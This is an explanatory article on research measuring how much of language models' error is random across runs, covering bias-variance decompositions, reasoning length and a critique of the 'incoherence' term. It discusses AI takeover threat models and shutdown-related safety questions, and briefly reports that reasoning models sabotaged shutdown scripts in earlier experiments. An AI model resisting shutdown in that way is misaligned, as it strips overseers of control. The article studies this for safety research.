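# Random error in language models as reasoning lengthens and tasks get harder

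## Random and systematic error in language models

When a language model gets a task wrong, running it again may give the same wrong result or a different one. Systematic error, or bias, is the part of a model's error that remains after averaging its results over many runs of the same task. Random error, or variance, is the part that comes from differences between runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the random share of error in several language models and reported that it grows as models reason for longer and take more actions.

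If two models each answer the same four-option chemistry question thirty times, and the correct answer is B, one model might answer D every time. The other might answer B twelve times, A seven times, C six times and D five times. Choosing the most common answer (majority voting) gives B for the second model, even though any single run had only a 40% chance of being correct. For the first model it gives D, and another thousand runs would not help.

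Voting has limits even against random error. It removes the noise and leaves the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If D had come up twelve times and B nine, the vote would have gone to D, and the user would reliably get the wrong answer even though the model sometimes gives the right one. Voting also requires a task that can be repeated. If a model deletes a customer's records on its first attempt, the user can't run 29 more attempts and take a vote, because the records are already gone.

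The distinction also matters to people who work on AI safety. A model that pursued a goal its developers did not intend would presumably push results the same way in every run, which would be systematic error. Failures that differ from run to run look more like accidents. But systematic error does not imply an unintended goal, because a model that has learned a wrong melting point will also repeat it in run after run.

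### Sampling, reasoning and agents

Repeated runs differ because language models generate text by sampling. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next step, so two runs that first differ at the tenth token may be trying quite different approaches by the thousandth.

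Users can reduce the randomness in how a model picks tokens, but plenty remains under settings like those Hägele and colleagues used for the Qwen3 models. They set the temperature to 0.6, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. They also allowed only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, or fewer if fewer were enough to cover 95% of the probability.

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely by rewarding correct final answers. Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model produces while working towards an answer, and it varies a good deal on its own, both between questions and between runs on the same question. A thinking budget is a setting that tells the model how much to reason. OpenAI's reasoning models offer low, medium and high settings, while the budgets for Anthropic's models in these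 experiments ran from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens. Two runs with the same token count can be long for different reasons, for example because the user asked for more reasoning or because the model got stuck.

An agent is a model that can act through software. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes its next command, until the model stops or reaches a limit. A chance difference early on changes the files as well as the text, and every later step starts from the altered files and text.

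### The four test sets

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of tasks.

GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists wrote them to be hard to answer with a search engine. MMLU is an older and mostly easier multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. To save computation, Hägele and colleagues used 100 MMLU questions per subject, 5,700 in all. On both tests they ran each model thirty times per question, three times with each of ten different sets of example questions placed before the real one. Random error on these tests therefore includes variation caused by the choice of examples as well as by random sampling of the model's answers.

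SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 tasks, each built on a real problem report from an open-source software project. The agent edits the project's code, and automatic checks (unit tests) then show whether the repair works and whether it broke anything else. Each model attempted all 500 tasks thirty times.

The model-written safety questions ask a model about its own inclinations, for example whether it would accept being shut down or let its developers change its training objective. Despite the set's name, Hägele and colleagues chose the portion written by humans, because they expected it to be of better quality. These questions have no factual answer, so the target is the option that the test's makers labelled as safe. On a question about being disconnected, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 switched between A and B on almost every run. The researchers picked that example because it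 was among the most variable in the set, so it is not typical.

All four sets have a fixed target, whether a correct letter, a passing test or a preferred option. Systematic deviation can only be measured against such a target. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can therefore conclude little about open-ended work or hidden goals.

### The 2023 essay and its survey

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a research scientist at Google Brain, wrote about this question before these experiments, in a March 2023 essay called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He argued against a familiar picture of AI risk, in which a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong objective pursues it so single-mindedly that it takes over the world along the way. That picture depends on the assumption that a machine much smarter than people will also be much more coherent, meaning that one consistent goal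 explains what it does.

Sohl-Dickstein doubted this. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage themselves. Language models that misbehave rarely seem to be pursuing some other clear goal instead of their instructions. Their behavior is poorly thought out and changes with the wording of the prompt or the random seed. He also expected complex systems to be harder to keep to a single purpose than simple ones. So he hypothesized the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

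To test it, he recruited people he knew. Four of them each listed one kind of entity: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people ranked all 60 listed entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both wrote a list and ranked, so 14 people took part, although Hägele and colleagues report 15 when they describe the design.

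The survey was informal but had decent controls. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis, shuffled the starting order for each of them, and asked no one about both intelligence and coherence. Every participant held or was working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Within each group of living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models, the entities with higher average ranks for intelligence had lower average ranks for coherence. Participants also ranked the models as far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence.

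The survey is weak evidence about the errors of language models because it recorded participants' impressions and didn't test any model on a question or task. If the participants shared a belief that clever systems are erratic, the graph would look the same whether or not that belief was true. Sohl-Dickstein raised a version of this problem himself, suggesting that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and that people may just understand fewer of the things a crow does.

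It is also unclear what the coherence ranking measured. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, possibly because of the wording. They were asked to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a self-undermining "hot mess". One reader pointed out that these criteria measure different things, in a comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique that RobertM posted on LessWrong in February 2026. The first two favour anything with a simple goal, so a thermostat can rank as more coherent than Google. Only the last concerns whether an entity's parts work against each other. An intelligent agent with many complicated aims would do badly on the first two criteria but might do well on the last.

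Ranks also don't measure amounts, so nobody can split a rank into random and systematic parts. The participants ranked the models of early 2023, before reasoning models existed.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive. Others doubted that even a solid survey would support his conclusion that a superhuman machine is unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong response from the same year, proposed asking how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings, since too much influence can be lethal whether or not the system is coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's own essay contains a similar objection. He treated effective capability as roughly the product of total capability and the fraction an agent applies coherently, so if total capability grows fast enough, the agent becomes more effective even while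 that fraction falls.

A footnote and a list of suggestions for follow-up work turned out to be more useful than the rest of the essay. In the footnote, he restated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, predicting that when a very capable AI fails to do what people want, the variance in its behaviour will outweigh the bias. One suggestion was to replace the rankings with something measurable, such as how much a model's performance changes with the random seed or with small changes to the task.

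### The 2026 paper and its revision

Alexander Hägele and Aryo Pradipta Gema took up that suggestion in the summer of 2025 as members of the Fellows Program, a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was the last author of their paper. The paper came out in January 2026 and a blog post in February. The work was also a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year.

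The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 comes in many sizes, which makes it suitable for comparing small models with large ones. The researchers also trained some very small models on an artificial task. Newer models have since replaced the mid-2025 reasoning models they tested, so the measurements need repeating before anyone applies them to the models of late 2026.

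What Hägele and colleagues computed for each model and task is the random share of error, meaning random error divided by total error. It runs from 0, when every run produces the same wrong result, to 1, when the deviations cancel out on average. They made three claims about it:

- The random share rises with reasoning length, on every question set and for every one of the main models.
- In coding tasks it rises with the number of actions an agent takes.
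- Larger models have a lower random share than smaller ones on easy questions but not on hard ones, where it stays level or goes up (critics dispute how to read these results).

The paper first called the random share of error "incoherence", and the name caused much of the trouble that followed. RobertM objected on 4 February 2026 that the paper and its publicity switched between this technical meaning and the ordinary one. By the technical definition, a broken model that prints the same answer for every input is perfectly coherent, while a model that makes very few errors can be highly incoherent if those errors are scattered, even though it might still be very good at achieving its goals. RobertM also thought it unserious to present the 2023 survey next to the experiments as a separate line of evidence. That complaint seems fair, because the survey explains where the hypothesis came from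 and can hardly count as a test of it.

A commenter writing as one of the authors accepted part of this. The commenter conceded that "coherence" was a confusing choice and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. People also use "coherence" to mean that a model makes few errors, or that the errors within a single transcript resemble each other, and the experiments tested neither. The commenter also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

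Hägele and colleagues then revised the paper and the blog post. They renamed the measure "error-incoherence", although the abstract on the conference's page for *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the old term. In the blog post, they changed the line "Variance dominates on complex tasks" to refer to errors on long tasks, and added that this is "our most robust finding". They now describe the link between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

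After the revision, the authors' side apologised in a comment for a blog post written in much more haste than the paper, but maintained that RobertM had misjudged the paper itself, above all its results on model size. The two sides were closer on reasoning length. RobertM had not challenged that half of the paper, and wrote that the paper could have honestly reported a rise in incoherence with task length.

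## How the random share of error is computed

To split a model's error into systematic and random parts, a researcher needs a target, a rule for averaging many runs into one central answer, and a measure of distance. The systematic part is the distance between the target and the central answer. The random part is the average distance between the central answer and the individual runs. Hägele and colleagues tried three measures of distance, only two of which give a random share for a whole set of questions.

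Statisticians usually apply this split to training, asking how much a model's predictions would change if they trained it again on different data or from a different random start. Hägele and colleagues instead took one finished model at a time and varied the sampling and, on GPQA and MMLU, the example questions. So if a model learned something false by chance during training, the resulting mistakes count as systematic, even if a retrained copy would not make them.

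Suppose a model always answers A after five of the ten example sets and always answers B after the other five. The examples fully determine its answer, but the thirty runs split evenly between A and B, so the disagreement counts as random error. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of prompt and sampling in a different setting. They asked 20 factual questions in three framings each, for example plainly, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. Wherever a model's answers varied appreciably, the variation within a single framing was several times the variation added by changing the framing. This suggests that sampling matters more than wording, but they did not vary example questions, and the models that varied most had extra training on narrow data.

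### Squared error

The simplest version turns each answer into a list of numbers, one per option. If the correct answer to a four-option question is B, the target is (0, 1, 0, 0), and a run that answers D becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). If a model gives probabilities instead of a letter, the probabilities themselves make up the list. Write $y$ for the target, $f$ for the answer in one run, $\hat f$ for the ordinary average of the answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ for averaging over runs. Then

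$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{\|y-\hat f\|^2}_{\text{systematic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f-f\|^2}_{\text{random}}$$

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists. Statisticians call this measure the Brier score. The random share is the last term divided by the first.

In the chemistry example, the two models each answered a question thirty times, and the correct answer was B. The model that always chose D has a total error of 2, all of it systematic, so its random share is 0. The other model chose A seven times, B twelve, C six and D five, so its average answer is roughly (0.23, 0.40, 0.20, 0.17). Its total error is 1.20, of which 0.48 is systematic and 0.72 is random, so its random share is 0.60. It has some systematic error, even though a majority vote would give the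 correct answer, because its average puts 60% of the weight on wrong options.

For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues applied the same split to lists of passed and failed unit tests.

### Cross-entropy

The main multiple-choice results use another measure, cross-entropy. For a single run this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct option, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. The formula in *The Hot Mess of AI* lacks the minus sign, which would make every error negative. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, gives the sign correctly. With the sign restored, the split is

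$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_c y[c]\log f[c]\Big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

Here $c$ runs over the options, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_c a[c]\log(a[c]/b[c])$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The systematic part is again the first term on the right-hand side.

The central answer $\bar f$ is a geometric mean. To compute it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the runs, exponentiates the averages and rescales the results to add up to 1. *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) lists the same average for cross-entropy. Confident runs affect it more than they affect an ordinary average. If one run gives the correct one of two options 99% and another run gives it 50%, the ordinary average is about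 75% and the geometric one 91%. Heskes proved that the split works only with the central answer that makes the random part as small as possible, so Hägele and colleagues had to use this mean.

To check the formula, let $Z$ be the sum of the geometric means before rescaling, so that $\log\bar f[c]=\mathbb{E}\log f[c]-\log Z$. Substituting this into the random part gives $-\log Z$. The systematic part is $-\log\bar f[k]=-\mathbb{E}\log f[k]+\log Z$, where $k$ is the correct option. Adding the two parts cancels $\log Z$ and leaves the expected cross-entropy. The random part doesn't depend on which option is correct. It is zero if all runs agree, since then $Z=1$, and positive if they differ, since then $Z<1$.

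A probability of zero would make the error infinite, so Hägele and colleagues added $10^{-12}$ to every probability and rescaled. A run that gives the correct option zero probability then has an error of 27.6, six times that of a run that gives it 1%.

The measure also penalizes unreadable answers less than wrong ones. When Google's Gemma 3 or Meta's Llama 3, two families of models without built-in reasoning, produced no usable answer, Hägele and colleagues assigned equal probabilities to all options. With four options, this gives a cross-entropy of 1.4, about a twentieth of the value for a wrong letter, and a squared error of 0.75, more than a third of the value for a wrong letter. They mention this as a reason for slight differences between the two versions of their GPQA results.

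### Why counting wrong answers gives no share

It would be more natural to score an answer 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The central answer is then the most common one, and the random part of the error is the fraction of runs that give a different answer.

Suppose a model chooses between two options and gets one question right in 60% of runs. Its most common answer is correct, so the systematic part is 0, and the 40% of runs that give the other answer make up the whole error. On a second question, the model is right in only 40% of runs. Its most common answer is now wrong, so the systematic part is 1, and the 40% of runs that give the other answer reduce the error to 0.6. Across both questions, the error adds up to 1.0, while the systematic parts add up to 1 and the random parts, 0.4 each, add up to 0.8. No fraction of the total error can be called the random part, because randomness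 raised the error on one question and lowered it on the other.

Hägele and colleagues therefore plotted the two parts separately for this measure and did not report the random share. Their appendix handles the problem by multiplying the random part by +1 or −1, but −1 is exact only when there are two answer options. With four options, when the model's most common answer is wrong, a run that gives a different answer may also be wrong, which does not reduce the error.

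Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proved that the split into bias and variance works for a whole family of distance measures, including squared error and the KL divergence. Each Bregman divergence comes from a convex function and measures how far the function at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another. Heskes proved something close to the converse. Apart from changes of variable, no other measure that is zero only for a perfect answer splits into parts that add up to the error, with a random part that doesn't depend on the target. Counting wrong answers falls outside this family, so a better definition of the parts wouldn't make it split this way.

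### From one question to a set

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the random error on all of them and divide by the total error on all of them:

$$\text{random share}=\frac{\sum_i \text{random error}_i}{\sum_i \text{total error}_i}$$

The random share for a set of questions is the average of the shares for the individual questions, weighted by the error on each. A question that the model always gets right has no weight, so adding more such questions does not change the overall share. A question that the model always gets wrong in the same way has a large weight and a share of 0, so it can lower the overall share a lot, even if the model is right and the answer key is wrong.

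### What the share means for letter answers

The paper stops at these definitions. Some further algebra, which is not in the paper, shows what the squared-error share amounts to when every run gives a single letter. Let $p$ be the fraction of runs that are correct. Let $\kappa$ be the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from different runs on the same question are identical. The total error is $2(1-p)$, and the random share is

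$$\frac{1+p-\kappa(1-p)}{2}$$

If the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, $\kappa$ is 1 and the random share is $p$. A model that is right 80% of the time has a random share of 0.8, and one that is right 20% of the time has a share of 0.2. If the model's errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, $\kappa$ is 1/3 and the share is $(1+2p)/3$.

So the share depends on both how often the model is right and how much its wrong answers vary. On four-option questions that a model gets right 90% of the time, the share ranges from 0.90, if the wrong answers are always the same, to 0.93, if they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. At 10% accuracy, it ranges from 0.10 to 0.40. The collision index itself is a better measure of whether wrong answers repeat, particularly for a model that is usually right.

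Cross-entropy behaves differently. Graham and colleagues worked out approximate formulas for letter answers and checked that these closely match the output of the original code. If $m$ is the fraction of runs that give the model's most common answer, the share for one question is about

$$\frac{1-m}{1-p}$$

When the most common answer is correct, $m$ equals $p$ and the share is close to 1, no matter how rarely the model makes a mistake. When there is only one possible wrong answer and $p$ is below 0.5, $m$ is $1-p$ and the share is about $p/(1-p)$.

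The jump comes from the geometric mean. A letter answer gives one option nearly all the probability and leaves the others about $10^{-12}$. With thirty runs, each extra run for an option multiplies its weight in the mean by about 2.5, so a lead of five runs becomes a ratio of about 100 to 1. The central answer therefore puts almost all its probability on the most common letter. For the model that answered B twelve times and A seven times, the cross-entropy share is 0.999, compared with 0.60 under squared error.

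Graham and colleagues invented four sets of votes on a three-option question and scored them with the original code. The table shows their results next to the squared-error shares, calculated from the formula with the collision index.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Cross-entropy share | Squared-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
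| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The model has the highest possible random share in the top row, where it is right eight times out of nine, and a lower share in the bottom row, where it picks evenly among the options. The everyday sense of "incoherence" would suggest the reverse. For letter answers, a cross-entropy share near 1 mostly means that majority voting would find the correct answer, or that the vote would be close.

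The same algebra works for sets. If the model has one rival answer per question, the squared-error share for the set is its accuracy averaged with weights proportional to the error on each question. An equivalent form is easier to interpret. With $a$ for the average accuracy and $v$ for the variance of accuracy from question to question, the share is

$$a-\frac{v}{1-a}$$

A model can score 90% on two sets of ten questions and have a very different random share of error on each. In the first set, it always gets the same nine questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, so the random share is 0. In the second, it gets each question right in 90% of runs, so the share is 0.9 by squared error and close to 1 by cross-entropy. This difference matters to a user because majority voting over thirty runs would nearly always correct the errors in the second set but would never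 correct the one in the first.

If the model always gets eight questions right and gets the other two right half the time, its accuracy is again 90% and its squared-error share is 0.5. If it gets all ten right half the time, its accuracy falls to 50% but the share is still 0.5. A harder set of questions can therefore have a higher, equal or lower random share than an easier one, depending on how the errors are distributed over the questions.

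A single question that the model always gets wrong can greatly lower the random share of error. Adding one to the ten questions that the model gets right 90% of the time cuts the squared-error share from 0.9 to 0.45, even though the model's behaviour on those ten hasn't changed.

### Stated probabilities

These formulas for letter answers don't apply exactly to the main multiple-choice results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. For those results, Hägele and colleagues asked for a probability for every option so the models could express uncertainty. The Qwen3 models answered with letters.

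The answer format can greatly change the random share. Suppose a model assigns 50% to the correct option and 20%, 20% and 10% to the others. If it states these same probabilities in every run, its random share is 0. If it must instead answer with a single letter, and picks each option with those probabilities, its squared-error share is 0.66 and its cross-entropy share is close to 1. The model is equally uncertain in both cases. But when it states probabilities, only changes in them from run to run count as random error, so doubt that it expresses identically every time counts as systematic error.

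When a model states probabilities close to 0 and 1, its answer is much like choosing a single letter, so the formulas for letter answers remain a rough guide for confident models. Hägele and colleagues ran the three models in both formats on GPQA and found the same qualitative pattern. The models also followed the format instructions well. The highest share of responses in the wrong format was 1.8%, for o4-mini at medium effort.

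### Other meanings of coherence

Consistency across runs is only one sense of coherence, as one of the paper's authors conceded in a comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Under the formulas, a model can make very few errors and still have a high random share. For example, a model that errs once in a thousand runs, with only one possible wrong answer, has a random share of 0.999. Hägele and colleagues wanted the measure to be separate from the error rate because they were studying what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

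Consistency within a transcript also doesn't determine the random share. A coding agent might misdiagnose a fault differently in each run, then make every edit in line with that run's diagnosis. Each transcript would look purposeful, but the random share could be high. Another agent might contradict itself throughout each run but always end up with the same broken program, which would make the random share 0.

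For AI safety, the worrying case is a model that picks a goal at random in each run and then pursues it competently. A commenter under the same critique doubted that such a system would be stable, because if it forgot what it was doing yesterday, it would probably pick a different goal today and flail over time. That seems right for a system with a poor memory, but an agent that writes its plan to a file could keep one goal for as long as the file lasts.

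Another commenter objected that varied behaviour is often the best behaviour. Game theorists call a plan that chooses among moves at random a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest plan is to play each move at random a third of the time, since an opponent can exploit any pattern. If a tester marked rock as the correct move, a player using this plan would have a cross-entropy share of 0.94, as in the bottom row of the table. The commenter added that exploration and creative writing also need variety, and that a model which always wrote the same story would be largely useless. The objection does little to weaken results on chemistry questions, where one answer is correct and switching gains nothing, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who applied the measure to negotiation or fiction.

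Graham and colleagues describe two more reasons why a perfectly coherent model might give conflicting answers. One is that the prompt may be ambiguous. In earlier experiments, reasoning models were told both to work through a series of problems and to allow their own shutdown, and they often sabotaged the shutdown script. This largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, so different runs may have interpreted the original instructions differently.

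The other reason is that a model may be indifferent between the options. When researchers forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, the models' choices varied from run to run. When other researchers added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. In their multiple-choice form, the safety questions also require a model to pick a letter, even if it has no preference. Since each question has a preferred answer, an indifferent model's random choices count as random error.

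## Longer reasoning and more random answers

Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with a higher random share of error. This held when they compared questions on which a model reasons briefly with questions on which it reasons at length, and when they compared short and long runs on the same question. But they observed how long the models reasoned and didn't control it, so these comparisons can't show that extra reasoning makes answers more random. Testing that requires making a model reason for longer, which several teams have tried.

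### Questions that take longer

For each model, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by average reasoning length across runs, split them into equal-sized groups and computed the random share for each group. On GPQA, the share rose with length for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The slopes differed between model families, but Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly identical slopes and levels, even though the larger ones were more accurate. The paper plots the slopes but gives no numbers for them.

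Both parts of the error grew with reasoning length, and the random part grew faster. This was true for squared error, cross-entropy and a count of wrong answers, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the trend.

Question difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with more random answers. Accuracy fell as reasoning length rose, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. But what is hard for models isn't quite the same as what is hard for people. Models reasoned for about equally long across the three GPQA categories that people rated hardest, but models from different companies tended to spend a long time on the same questions. Something about those questions makes models reason longer, and it may also make their answers vary.

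Lower accuracy alone doesn't raise the random share of letter answers, so the errors must also be distributed differently. In the groups with short reasoning, most of the error must come from a few questions that the model gets wrong in the same way nearly every time. In the groups with long reasoning, more of the error must come from questions that the model sometimes gets right or gets wrong in different ways.

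A few mistakes in the answer key could produce this pattern. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and the key is wrong for three in each group. The model answers those three the same way in every run and is always marked wrong. On the other 97, it is right in 99% of runs if the questions are easy and 70% if they are hard, and its wrong answers to any one question are all the same. The random share of squared error is then 0.24 for the easy group and 0.63 for the hard group. Correcting the key would change the shares to 0.99 and 0.70, reversing the trend. Facts that the model has learned wrongly would have the same effect as wrong keys.

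Hägele and colleagues assume in their calculations that no labels are wrong. This common simplification matters most in the easy groups, where there is little other error, so a few mislabeled questions can make up a large share of the total.

Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini stated probabilities in the main results, so they could have reported the same doubt about a hard question in every run. But their probabilities changed more from run to run on the questions that took longer, so the trend in these models wasn't just the result of choosing an answer letter at random when their doubt was stable.

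### The safety questions

The results on the model-written safety questions are weaker. In the multiple-choice version, Hägele and colleagues found that the random share rose with reasoning length on questions about a model's wish to survive, which their main figure shows. An appendix figure covers other topics, but the researchers say they left out question sets without noticeable trends, so the figure can't show how common the trend is. Even among the included sets, the results varied and were sometimes noisy.

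A higher random share on these questions may also reflect safer behavior. On a question with two options, a model that picks the unsafe option in 90% of runs has a squared-error share of 0.1, while a model that picks the safe option in 90% of runs has a share of 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the shares are 0.11 and almost 1. If the share rises with length, the model's answers may be varying more, or it may be choosing the safe option more often on the questions it reasons about for longer. The share alone can't distinguish these cases, so one also has to look at the amounts of systematic and random error.

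Hägele and colleagues also removed the options and let the models answer in their own words. They discarded the reasoning and used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. For each question, they averaged the lists from thirty runs and computed the mean squared distance of the lists from that average. With a few exceptions, the answers were further apart on questions where the models reasoned longer.

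This distance measures how much the answers spread, not what share of their error is random. The open-ended answers have no target here, so there is no systematic error to compare the spread with. The distance also counts differences in wording, so a model that agrees to be shut down in all thirty runs, but phrases it thirty ways, still has some spread.

Graham and colleagues give an idea of how large that effect can be. They collected twenty open-ended answers per question from each of 29 models and grouped them in two ways. A judge model, asked to separate only contradictory positions, found an average of 1.5 groups per question. Clustering the answers by embeddings from a smaller OpenAI model produced an average of 6.3. When the judge found a contradiction, clustering nearly always separated the answers too, but it also separated many compatible answers.

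The same experiment included 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some much newer than Sonnet 4. All twenty answers to a question took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The questions included 30 on AI safety. Graham and colleagues picked questions with clear meanings and high stakes, or with an obviously desirable answer, and ran the models with little or no reasoning, so their results can't show whether answers become more random as reasoning lengthens. The results suggest that answers can be spread out in an embedding even when they take the same position.

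### Long and short runs on the same question

A better comparison holds the question fixed. For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues split the runs at the median reasoning length into a shorter half and a longer half. They then computed the accuracy and the random share for each half. Since both halves contain the same questions, a difference between them can't come from some questions being harder than others.

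The random share was substantially higher in the longer half for the three commercial models and for Qwen3, while accuracy was similar in the two halves. For coding agents, a split by number of actions gave a similar result. Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as dramatic in their blog post.

Two questions, each with one tempting wrong answer, are enough to show how two sets of runs can be equally accurate but have such different errors.

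| | Correct on question 1 | Correct on question 2 | Accuracy | Random share (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Long runs | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

The short runs always get the first question right and the second one wrong, so all of their error is systematic. The long runs get each question right half the time. They lose as many correct answers on the first question as they gain on the second, so overall accuracy is the same. Under cross-entropy, the random share of the long runs' error would be about 0.95.

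The real result must have a similar structure. Let $a$ be the accuracy in one half, and let $D$ be the chance that two runs from that half give different letters to the same question, averaged over questions. For letter answers, the squared-error share is

$$\frac{D}{2(1-a)}$$

If $a$ is the same in both halves, only $D$ can make the shares differ. So two long runs on the same question disagree more often than two short runs do.

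This makes the median split much stronger evidence than the comparison of length groups. As Graham and colleagues point out, a model can get a higher share just by making fewer mistakes, even if it changes its answer less often. That can't happen when accuracy is equal, because the fraction of wrong runs is the same in both halves. The argument is strongest for Qwen3, which answered with letters, because when models state probabilities, two halves can have the same accuracy and still differ somewhat in total error.

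Long runs could disagree more because they are right about half the time on questions that short runs always or never get right, as in the table, or because their wrong answers are spread over more options. We can't distinguish these explanations from the published shares, but we could with the collision index for each half, and the researchers have released their code and data.

The split has some technical weaknesses, but none invalidates the comparison. Thirty runs leave only about fifteen per half. When Hägele and colleagues used 100 runs of o3-mini to check how many they needed, the averages over all questions took around thirty runs to become stable. With fifteen runs, the squared-error calculation underestimates the random part by about 7%, but it does so in both halves, so they can still be compared. If some of the ten sets of example questions prompt a model to reason for longer,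 the two halves also differ in their prompts, not just in reasoning length.

### Why long runs might vary more

The questions themselves may explain why longer reasoning comes with more random answers. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, but a long one can make a case for almost any of them. In a chemistry question, for example, applying the textbook rule may take three lines and lead to B, but someone writing two pages can find an exception to the rule that favours C or a side reaction that favours D. Anyone who reasoned at length about such a question, including a human expert, would have more ways to reach a different answer.

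The median split doesn't rule out this possibility, because it compares arguments of different lengths about the same question. If the objection is right, long runs do vary more, but the variation isn't evidence of anything about the models, let alone that they lose track of their goal as they go on. Length could still be a cause of the variation, since a longer argument could lead to more possible answers.

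Long runs may instead be the ones in which the model was uncertain. If its first approach works and the check comes out right, the model stops. If an early mistake leaves it with two conflicting results, it keeps going until it settles on one. If so, length is a symptom of uncertainty, and cutting a long run short would not have made its answer more reliable.

Independent evidence supports this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a test by Devic and colleagues of reasoning length as a sign of confidence. Their score is 0.5 if length is useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Reasoning models scored between 0.62 and 0.79, and models without reasoning training scored between 0.56 and 0.60. However, the score compares answers to different questions, so some of the signal comes from how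 hard the questions are.

This explanation does not easily account for the equal accuracy of the two halves, because a model that is unsure in its long runs should be wrong more often in them. The explanation could still hold if the short runs include enough confident mistakes, like those on question 2 in the table, to offset the confident correct answers. That is plausible on a test as hard as GPQA, but it needs checking question by question.

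These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when someone makes a model reason for longer. Its answers should become more random if a longer argument lets it reach more possible answers, but not necessarily if length only accompanies randomness without causing it.

### Larger thinking budgets

A thinking budget comes closest to a fair test of whether longer reasoning makes answers more random, because a user sets it before the model sees the question. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same GPQA questions with small and large budgets. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered the random share of error for every model except Sonnet 4. The paper lists budget settings for only three models, so the evidence for this drop apparently comes only from o3-mini and o4-mini.

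Random error's share of total error fell only slightly, but total error probably fell too as accuracy rose. If so, the amount of random error fell by more than its share did. A larger reasoning budget made the models' runs agree more with each other.

So within a given reasoning budget, longer runs vary more, but raising the budget doesn't make the model's answers vary more. Both can be true if length is mostly a symptom of uncertainty. Similarly, the students who spend longest on an exam problem are often the least sure of their answer, but giving the whole class another hour doesn't make anyone less sure.

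The result counts against the idea that long arguments make answers more random simply by making more options look plausible, but doesn't refute it. More reasoning could make more options look plausible and also give the model time to reject the bad ones, with the second effect slightly stronger. Hägele and colleagues similarly suspect that larger reasoning budgets help models backtrack and correct errors, but they could not check this because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how their budgets work.

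That secrecy also limits what the experiment can prove, because a model's reasoning budget is not the same as the length of its reasoning. A low budget might cut a model off before it finishes and force it to guess. Raising the budget would then make answers more consistent by removing the guesses, but this would reveal little about a model that already had as much room as it needed. The most useful test would use the highest budgets, with models that had finished reasoning and were told to continue.

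### Making a model continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran a version of that test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* They used three small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, already trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait" and let the model continue. They repeated this several times per question on three sets of mathematics problems.

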